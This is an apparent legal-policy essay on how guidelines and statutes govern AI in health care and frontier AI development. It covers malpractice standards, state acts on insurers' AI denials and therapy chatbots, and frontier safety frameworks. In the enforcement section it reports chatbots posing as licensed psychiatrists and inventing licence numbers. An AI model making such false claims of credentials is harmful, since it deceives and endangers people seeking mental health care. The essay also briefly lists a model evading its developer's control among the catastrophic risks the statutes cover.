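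The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024. Restatements organise the law that courts have made and sometimes propose changes to it. They are not binding until a court adopts them, which courts often do. Compared with the traditional rule, this one relies less on custom and more on what the profession regards as competent care. Section 6(b) gives practice guidelines a formal role in proving what care is competent, but does not make them conclusive.

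Lawyers for patients have reason to be wary of treating compliance with guidelines as strong evidence of reasonable care. Medical societies write most guidelines, and their members are the people whom patients sue, so the profession would partly be writing its own defence. Guidelines also describe typical patients, and their authors are not in court to explain whether they had someone like the plaintiff in mind. In a 1990s experiment, Maine let doctors in a few specialties use compliance with state-approved guidelines as a defence, but did not let patients use the same guidelines against them. Few doctors relied on this defence.

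The main answer is that formally recognising a guideline does not give doctors immunity. A patient's expert can still argue that the guideline is outdated, biased or unsuited to the case, and the patient can use a guideline that the doctor ignored. Doing without guidelines also has a drawback, because juries then depend more heavily on experts chosen and paid by each side. This answer is convincing as long as both sides can use guidelines on the same terms, which they could not do under Maine's scheme.

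The effect of section 6(b) on AI guidance is less clear. A practice guideline usually recommends care for a condition, such as when to scan a patient for a blood clot, while a college's AI guidance is mostly about how doctors should use a type of tool. A court could treat the AI guidance as a practice guideline or simply as something an expert may cite. Either way, vague wording would limit its value, because a jury could not tell from an instruction like "review the output" how much review was enough.

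### A worked example: the swollen calf

Suppose a woman in Newfoundland sees her family doctor about a sore, slightly swollen calf. An AI tool in the clinic's record system rates the chance of a blood clot as low and recommends painkillers. Her file does not include the major knee surgery she had five weeks ago at a clinic elsewhere, so the tool does not take it into account. The doctor accepts the recommendation. Six days later a clot reaches her lungs and leaves her with lasting damage.

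The province's guideline tells doctors to review AI output and not to let the tools replace clinical reasoning. The patient's lawyer would use it to show that the doctor had fair warning and that relying on the tool alone was not accepted practice. The strongest evidence would still come from ordinary medical practice. The Wells score, a common checklist for leg clots, adds a point for major surgery in the past twelve weeks, so an expert could testify that a competent doctor would have asked about recent surgery.

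The doctor's lawyer would point out that the guideline only makes recommendations and does not prescribe a method of review. That defence would be weak if the doctor asked nothing. It would be good if the notes showed that the doctor examined the leg and asked about recent operations, and that the patient forgot to mention hers. The doctor would then have reviewed the output, and the guideline would help the defence.

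The patient must also prove causation. Her expert would have to show that a question about surgery would probably have led to a scan, that the scan would have found the clot, and that treatment would have prevented the damage. If the clot formed after the appointment, she loses even though the doctor ignored the guideline. The College could still investigate the doctor, because discipline does not depend on harm.

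In the reverse case, the tool has the surgery on file and recommends an urgent scan, but the doctor diagnoses a muscle strain and sends the patient home. The guideline helps the doctor more here, because it cannot tell doctors to rely on their own judgement and also require them to obey the software. The patient would argue that using judgement means considering the warning and having a reason to reject it. Her expert could cite the Federation's document, which has no authority in Canada but is more specific about overriding AI. The warning would also hurt the doctor's defence, since it shows that the doctor had notice of the risk and could have ordered a scan.

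The country would matter most in this second version. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have diagnosed a strain on those findings, and whether that opinion was logical given the recent surgery. An American jury could simply prefer the patient's expert. If the doctor had overridden the tool without looking at the leg, the defence would probably fail in either country.

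In all of these versions, the appointment notes would be some of the most important evidence. If an entry read "AI suggests scan; pain began during exercise, no swelling on measurement, return in 48 hours if worse", the doctor's expert could defend the decision it records, and the patient's expert could criticise the entry, for example for leaving out the surgery.

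## Medical associations and statutes on insurers and therapy chatbots

A medical board can discipline a doctor who relies carelessly on AI, but not an insurer that refuses to pay for treatment or a company that runs a therapy chatbot. Health professions that want rules for those businesses have to persuade a legislature. California's doctors did so in 2024, when the state passed an act on insurers' use of AI, and in 2025 Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy. There is clear evidence that a professional association shaped California's act, but much less evidence that one shaped the therapy acts.

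### What the American Medical Association asked for

American insurers often make doctors get approval before providing a treatment, a process known as prior authorisation. Insurers do this to avoid paying for medically unnecessary care, which helps keep premiums down, but it can delay treatment. Insurers have used software to help with these decisions for years.

The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary association of doctors, has no authority over insurers. In 2023 its House of Delegates adopted a policy in favour of more oversight of the AI that insurers use to review claims and requests. The AMA cited a report by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The policy, which the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* reproduces,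 asks regulators to look at whether insurers' process includes:

- accurate, up-to-date criteria from specialty societies' guidelines and peer-reviewed research
- review by doctors and other professionals who have expertise in the service and no incentive to deny care
- a human examination of the patient's records before any denial

The last condition matters most in a case like Cigna's, where doctors made the decisions at least on paper, since a rule requiring a doctor to decide does little if the doctor never opens the file.

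The delegates went further at their 2026 meeting. Henry reports in *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization* that the AMA will press for AI-informed denials to be open to review by a physician in the same specialty as the treating doctor. It will also seek laws requiring doctors who review requests for insurers to hold a licence in the relevant state. Medical boards could then discipline those doctors, which would give the boards some influence over insurers.

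### SB 1120

The California Medical Association (CMA) sponsored SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that proposes it and organises support, while a legislator, in this case Senator Josh Becker, carries it. According to the CMA's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024), emergency doctor Anna Yap testified for the association that April. She argued that federal regulators evaluate the AI doctors use to detect cancer, but the tools insurers use to decide whether to pay for treatment get little independent oversight.

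Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The governor signed the act on September 28, 2024, and it took effect in January 2025.

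Much of this was already law. *SB 1120* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), an analysis of the bill, notes that California already prohibited anyone except a licensed physician or competent professional from denying care as medically unnecessary. The bill added an explicit ban on denials by software and set conditions for any tool that insurers use in these reviews. The tool must consider the individual patient and not rely solely on group data. Regulators must be able to inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy. It must also not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", which would be extremely strict if a regulator applied it literally.

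Software can apparently still approve care, because the ban covers only denying, delaying or modifying it. But the next sentence of the act reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and an approval could count as one.

The Department of Managed Health Care can fine a health plan for each failure to comply, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It also checks compliance during periodic on-site surveys. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. The state's Insurance Commissioner can penalise the insurers that the department does not regulate. A reviewer who confirms a denial in 1.2 seconds has not considered the patient's history, so the act would cover a case like Cigna's. But the act sets no minimum time for a review, and a regulator would need records of what the reviewers looked at.

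Sponsorship and testimony are good evidence of the CMA's influence. The AMA's policy is a less likely source for the act's text. The policy and the act both require a person to look at the patient's case, but they share no distinctive wording, and the act's AI provisions do not mention reviewers' incentives. The CMA wrote that the bill "adopts federal guidance" against faulty and biased tools, and three insurers' associations that opposed parts of the bill agreed that much of it seemed to mirror federal guidelines.

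The CMA did not get everything it had promoted. In April 2024 it publicised a ban on discrimination based on specific characteristics, including expected length of life, degree of medical dependency and quality of life. The final act prohibits only discrimination that already violates state or federal law. The insurers' associations also objected to a requirement that reviewers work in the same or a similar specialty as the doctor making the request, saying it would add costs. The final act omits this requirement and relies on the older test of competence.

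### Insurer acts in other states

Four states passed acts on insurers' decisions in 2025, according to the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Lists for 2026 differ slightly, partly because they cover different kinds of act. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states, and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) adds Minnesota and Indiana.

| State | Year | Main rule |
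|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2025 | The insurer's medical director must individually review each medical-necessity denial and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Maryland | 2025 | AI must not replace a health care provider's judgement; insurers report every quarter whether they used it in denials |
| Nebraska | 2025 | AI cannot be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
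| Texas | 2025 | An automated system cannot make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Minnesota | 2026 | AI alone cannot deny coverage |
| Utah | 2026 | Reviewers must use independent medical judgement; insurers disclose their AI use |
| Iowa, Washington | 2026 | An algorithm cannot have the final word on a denial |
| Illinois, Indiana | 2026 | AI cannot "downcode" a claim, meaning pay it at a lower rate than the doctor billed, without a physician's involvement |

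The acts in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not take effect until January 1, 2027, and the Illinois act on downcoding takes effect a year later.

The difference between "sole basis" and "wholly or partly" could matter a great deal when a doctor skims and signs a software recommendation, such as one to end a stroke patient's stay in a rehabilitation unit. In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the signature means the software was not the sole basis. That argument would be harder to make in Texas, where the software arguably made part of the decision. Arizona avoids the question by regulating what the medical director does. Its legislators started with a bill about AI and ended with a rule that covers any source of advice. In its 2026 policy, the AMA asks states to limit the use of automated systems as the "sole basis" for denials, which is weaker than the Texas rule.

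The agreement between these acts and the AMA's position is not evidence that the AMA wrote them. The AMA did lobby for such laws. At a July 2025 meeting of the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which drafts model acts, it supported limits on insurers' AI, while the industry called a model act premature. But states also had other texts to copy. Maryland's conditions closely resemble California's, including the rule against relying on group data and the ban on using patient data beyond its "intended and stated" purpose. Utah's rule against relying solely on another source's recommendation, described in PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, resembles Arizona's. The *Tracker* from Public Citizen, a consumer group, offers legislators a model bill.

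State insurance regulators also wrote soft law. In December 2023, their national association issued a model bulletin reminding insurers that existing laws apply to decisions they make with AI, and 24 states had adopted it by August 2025.

### The Illinois and Nevada therapy acts

Early in 2025 the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission to act on chatbots that pose as therapists. The Commission can pursue deceptive products, but the states license therapists, and two of them passed laws on therapy chatbots that summer. Neither act mentions the association, so its warnings are evidence that it agreed with the legislators, but not that it influenced the text.

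Illinois Representative Barbara Hernandez compared the problem to a patient with stomach pain being diagnosed by "some chatbot imitating a real doctor", according to the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025). The resulting act is the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*. Nevada's act is the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025).

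| Subject | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Cannot provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Cannot offer AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or claim that their AI can provide such care |
| What therapists may use AI for | Scheduling, billing, records and therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data | Scheduling, billing, records, session notes and operational data |
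| What therapists may not use AI for | Talking to clients therapeutically, making independent decisions, detecting emotions, or drafting treatment plans without reviewing them | Anything connected with providing care directly to a patient, apart from administrative support |
| Safeguards | Written notice and consent before AI is used with a recorded or transcribed session | Independent review of AI-generated notes and data; compliance with privacy law |
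| Psychiatrists | Not covered | Covered |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000 per violation, for companies and therapists | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; professional discipline for therapists |

In Illinois, a client cannot give consent by accepting general terms of use. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation sets the fine after a hearing, based on the harm and the circumstances. In Nevada, health officials can investigate companies and sue for the penalty, while licensing boards handle violations by therapists. Nevada's act classifies a therapist's violation as unprofessional conduct. New Mexico's medical board threatened discipline in a policy, which left open whether a violation would count as unprofessional conduct.

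Nevada also prohibits public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Another provision requires the state to publish best practices for people who turn to AI for mental health support, so the statute will also produce some soft law.

Neither act clearly covers a general chatbot that people use for emotional support. Nevada's ban on products depends on the words "specifically programmed", which probably exclude a general assistant unless its maker promotes it as a therapist. Illinois defines therapy more broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by changing its marketing, even if users keep discussing the same problems with the chatbot.

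The AMA describes the Illinois act as not applying to physicians, because the act's definition of a "licensed professional" excludes them. But the act allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy, so a literal reading would bar psychiatrists from providing it. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this.

NASW Nevada, the state's association of social workers, has explained the act to its members more loosely than the text allows. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* says that only licensed people may perform therapy, assessment and diagnosis, but that members can still use AI tools to assist with "these tasks". The act permits AI only for administrative support, so a social worker who followed this advice and used AI to help with a diagnosis could face discipline.

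### Copies of the Illinois act

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont restricted AI therapy in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). "Ban" is a loose description of some of these laws. Vermont, for example, lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law if they review and approve the services.

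It is easier to show that Illinois influenced the new therapy laws than that any association did. Manatt Health describes these laws as drawing heavily on the Illinois framework, and the Colorado and Maine acts contain three of Illinois's four prohibitions on therapists in nearly the same words. Utah took a different approach in 2025, allowing companies to offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI, protect personal information and follow limits on advertising.

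### Enforcement against chatbot companies

There seem to be no publicly reported penalties under the Illinois act. In the most prominent case so far, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI, in May 2026 under an older law, the state's Medical Practice Act. One of the site's chatbots had allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state argued that the company itself was practising medicine without a licence and asked for an injunction, which does not require proof that a patient was hurt.

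A reporter for Spotlight PA, a news organisation, then tried other companion chatbots, and characters on five more websites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*).

By October, Character Technologies was in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had asked for user protections in any sale of the business, which holds private conversations about people's mental health. Some of the company's limits on minors' use were voluntary, and the states worried that a buyer could reverse them.

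### The charge of professional self-protection

All these acts reserve work for members of a profession, and critics say they restrict access to care. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state could be denying residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. A randomised trial at Dartmouth College, published in 2025, provides some evidence that such treatment is possible. People with depression who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, a larger improvement than in a waiting-list group. But researchers monitored the conversations, and a comparison with a waiting list cannot show whether the chatbot was as good as a therapist.

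Supporters can reply that a chatbot that invents a licence number is dangerous no matter who benefits from a ban. The acts also restrict therapists. An Illinois therapist cannot have a chatbot run sessions and bill for twice as many clients, though this rule also protects therapists from colleagues who would do that and charge less. Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, which a profession that only wanted to exclude competitors might have tried to restrict.

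The objection is more convincing on research. Vermont exempts studies that an ethics or privacy board oversees. Nevada has no such exception. Its ban covers any AI therapy system that a company makes available to a person in the state, so a trial like Dartmouth's might be illegal there. That would make it harder to collect evidence that could justify relaxing the ban. Colorado's rule that insurers may not pay for psychotherapy by an AI system protects therapists' income most directly.

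Doctors have a financial interest in the insurer acts too, because they are paid for care that insurers would otherwise refuse to cover. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reported that insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024. That figure does not measure how many denials were wrong or involved AI. In lawsuits against UnitedHealthcare and Humana, patients alleged that 90% of one algorithm's denials were faulty.

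The charge that doctors are protecting their own interests is fairly weak against SB 1120, since California had already reserved these denials for clinicians. It is stronger against the AMA's demand for reviewers in the same specialty, which would create work for specialists and make each denial more expensive. But a specialist is also more likely to spot a bad denial, so the demand could serve both doctors and patients.

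### Federal law and the state acts

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. It also threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and lawyers at Husch Blackwell, quoted by PYMNTS, point out that only Congress can. By the summer of 2026 the Justice Department had intervened only against Colorado's general act on AI discrimination, which the legislature then replaced with a narrower one. The insurer and therapy acts remain in force.

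A draft bill that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026 would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, so it would not affect the insurer acts or the rules for therapists. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" for therapy is closer to a law on development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Its effect on the insurer and therapy laws would depend on how Congress defined state AI laws.

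Older federal laws already limit the state laws on insurers more than these proposals would. They largely prevent states from regulating the health plans that large employers fund themselves and Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose. The California committee's main example of algorithmic denials was a lawsuit over UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, which SB 1120 probably does not cover.

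Since January 2026, Medicare has used AI to review requests for certain services in six states. The six include Arizona, Texas and Washington, whose acts limit insurers' use of AI but do not bind a federal programme. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to stop Medicare from spending money on these reviews in the 2027 fiscal year, but by the summer neither chamber had passed the spending bill.

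## Frontier AI: from company frameworks to statutes

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed acts requiring frontier AI developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. This central requirement comes from norms that the companies first wrote for themselves, and one company promised it in September 2023. None of the states adopted the most demanding part of that promise, which was to stop if the safeguards were not ready.

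### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Claude 2, then its current model, was at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves. Each level came with security and deployment measures that Anthropic had to put in place first.

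If it could not do so in time, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It would test for warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. It also promised to:

- manage its finances so that it could afford a pause
- appoint an officer to report to the board each quarter on how it was carrying out the policy
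- give staff an anonymous way to report breaches

Anthropic's policy was more precise than most of the professional guidance that appeared in the same period, but it was not binding. The board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. The idea came partly from outside Anthropic. The company credited a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models, were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice.

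In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's interest in such policies and wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt them.

### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France the following February. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, covered far more companies than Anthropic's policy but was less precise, with no safety levels or testing schedule. Each company sets its own thresholds for "intolerable" risk, explains how it chose them and gives examples.

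A version of the pause survived in the companies' commitment, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. They also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach, an idea that later reappeared in the state acts.

More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But no one could enforce the commitments, and not every signatory kept them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts only eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks.

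### The EU Code of Practice

The EU passed its law first and then commissioned soft law to fill in the details. The AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article gives little detail on how to do this and does not mention a safety framework, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice.

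Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signatories of its safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework and must give the Commission's AI Office access to it. They may develop or release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The companies set the criteria themselves but have to justify them to a regulator, which neither Anthropic's policy nor the Seoul text required.

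The code is not law, and signing it is voluntary. However, Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act until official technical standards exist. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signatories will probably face fewer questions from the regulator, and the Commission can take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

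Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or through outside experts
- require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act and the state acts in California and New York. This seems overstated for the AI Act, since EU negotiators reached political agreement on it in December 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published its policy. The claim fits the Act's code of practice much better.

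### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, follows that report. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the act as "commonsense guardrails" that would also support innovation.

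The California legislature acknowledges in the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers have "voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice". It adds that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public, so reporting has to be mandatory.

Large developers must therefore "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including:

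- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- measures to reduce the risks
- assessments by third parties
- security for model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run the model
- risks from the company's internal use of its own models

SB 53's requirement that companies "comply with" their own frameworks makes the biggest legal difference, because California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its framework. Marchant had suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that publicly commit to a code and then break it. SB 53 creates a similar power at state level and also requires companies to make the commitment.

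California also defined "catastrophic risk" more broadly than Anthropic had in one respect. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed harm directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The act covers a model that would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it counts only three types of incident: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control.

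Each company still decides what to do about these risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, calls it a "very light-touch approach" that does not prescribe any particular standards. In response to opponents, legislators had already removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two technology industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended.

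The legislators also narrowed the incidents that companies have to report. The act counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If intruders copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the company would probably not have to report the theft to the state, even though the stolen model could be used for an attack later.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

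New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and in 2026 the legislature replaced its text with one that is largely the same as California's act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding about voluntary frameworks nearly word for word and lists the same ten subjects, but it drops the ban on deployment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it also drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

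New York still went further than California in a few places. Its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which is harder to do with general statements than describing how it "approaches" them, the word California uses. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could make the duties more precise without a new act. California's legislators had removed a similar but narrower power from their bill, which would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

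Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states now use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first to require independent audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
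|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | A framework, updated as needed after a yearly review; a report with each new model, including risk assessments | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the audit report |
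| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours after the company has facts to support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
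| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones | The same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and the audits |

The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version that one chamber passes and sends to the other. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Illinois's framework duty starts later, but this should matter little because a company that sells its models nationwide already needs a framework for California.

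The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks, which includes following its own framework. Auditors must have access to unredacted documents. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make their pay depend on the result. They also assess the company's internal controls. But they compare the company's conduct only with its own framework and the act's list of subjects, so an auditor who thought the thresholds were far too high would have no clear duty to report that.

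The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI safety has no settled equivalent. A standard written in the next year could become binding in Illinois without another vote. The act's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" gives soft law less force, because a company only has to describe how it approaches incorporating them.

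### What entered the law and what did not

The three states turned much of Anthropic's 2023 policy into duties to describe and disclose, but left out its limits on training and release.

| Anthropic's 2023 policy | The three state acts |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with a testing schedule | Companies describe their own thresholds; no schedule |
| Security and deployment measures for each safety level | Companies describe their own measures |
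| Evaluation results published "where possible" | Summaries required with each new model, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
| Anonymous reporting of breaches by staff | Required in California and Illinois, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Board approval for changes to the policy | Not required; companies publish material changes and a justification within 30 days |
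| External audits, suggested for level 4 | Required in Illinois |
| Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | Not required |
| Financial planning for a pause | Not required |

The acts come closest to requiring a pause in their rule that a company's framework must cover how it reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". A company could comply by describing a careful review that never stops a release.

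The states also added duties that Anthropic's policy did not contain. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months. This matters because a company may use its best model for months before releasing it. All three acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

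Similar wording suggests that the states may have drawn on Anthropic's documents. The acts define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and *Responsible Capability Scaling* had described Anthropic's policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols". The shared phrase is too short to prove direct copying, and the drafters could have found it elsewhere.

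The limits of this approach became clear within two months of SB 53 taking effect, when Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026 with a third version that dropped the pause. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause or delay, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

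The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies instead on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, external review and recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The act requires a company to follow its current framework but lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then trained a model without the promised safeguards, it could have faced a penalty. Anthropic avoided that risk by deleting the promise first, so the act gives companies a legal reason to promise less.

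The EU code may still hold Anthropic to part of its old promise. As a signatory, Anthropic has committed to proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and deleting a sentence from its own policy does not change that commitment. But judging whether risks are "acceptable" gives the company more discretion than a rule requiring specific safeguards for specific capabilities.

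thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long commentary, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. That goes too far, because the publication of test results and risk reports has continued and is now compulsory. The criticism is fair about any commitment that would cost a company its position in the race. Anthropic's own explanation points the same way, since it amounts to saying that a pause is feasible only if the law also binds competitors. New York's legislature came close to such a law in June 2025 with its ban on deployment, and then repealed it before it took effect.

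### How this differs from the professions

When a court or licensing body makes professional guidance binding, it decides what the duty is. The Supreme Court of Florida, for example, wrote its own sentence about citations instead of adopting the Bar's text. Under the state acts on frontier AI, the legislature chooses the subjects, but each company writes the rule that will bind it. The company can also amend that rule, and has 30 days to publish an explanation.

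The acts also contain nothing like a licence to practise. New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. However, the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contact people, and neither act lets officials reject it because a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU comes closer to licensing because the Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, but the company could still develop others.

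No body disciplines individual engineers. A lawyer who signs a false brief can lose the right to practise, but an engineer who signs off on a model after skipping the required tests has no licence to lose. The company may face a penalty, while the engineer can take a job at another laboratory. The acts mention individual employees mainly to protect them. In California and Illinois, a company may not retaliate against staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation. This gives those engineers a right to speak up, but a professional code would usually also require them to.

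Enforcement is also weaker because violations are harder to detect. Judges and opponents can check the citations in a brief, but if a company skips a test that its framework requires, hardly anyone outside would know unless an employee reported it. The Illinois audits address this problem, but they will not begin until 2028.

### Do the acts only lock in existing practice?

Critics can argue that the statutes lock in what the industry was already doing. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks. The Assembly committee confirmed that SB 53 set no particular standards, and a company that publishes its disclosures in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, counts as having complied. One leading developer backed the bill. On this view, the states gave legal approval to a level of caution that companies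 had chosen for themselves, and having a law in place now makes it harder to argue for a stronger one.

Defenders of the bill can point out that voluntary practice was very uneven. By GovAI's count, some companies that signed in Seoul have no framework, and a statute applies to them and to companies that never signed. The bill also went beyond what companies had promised by requiring incident reports with deadlines and quarterly summaries of internal risks, and by penalizing false statements. Several industry groups fought it, which would be hard to explain if it had merely described existing practice.

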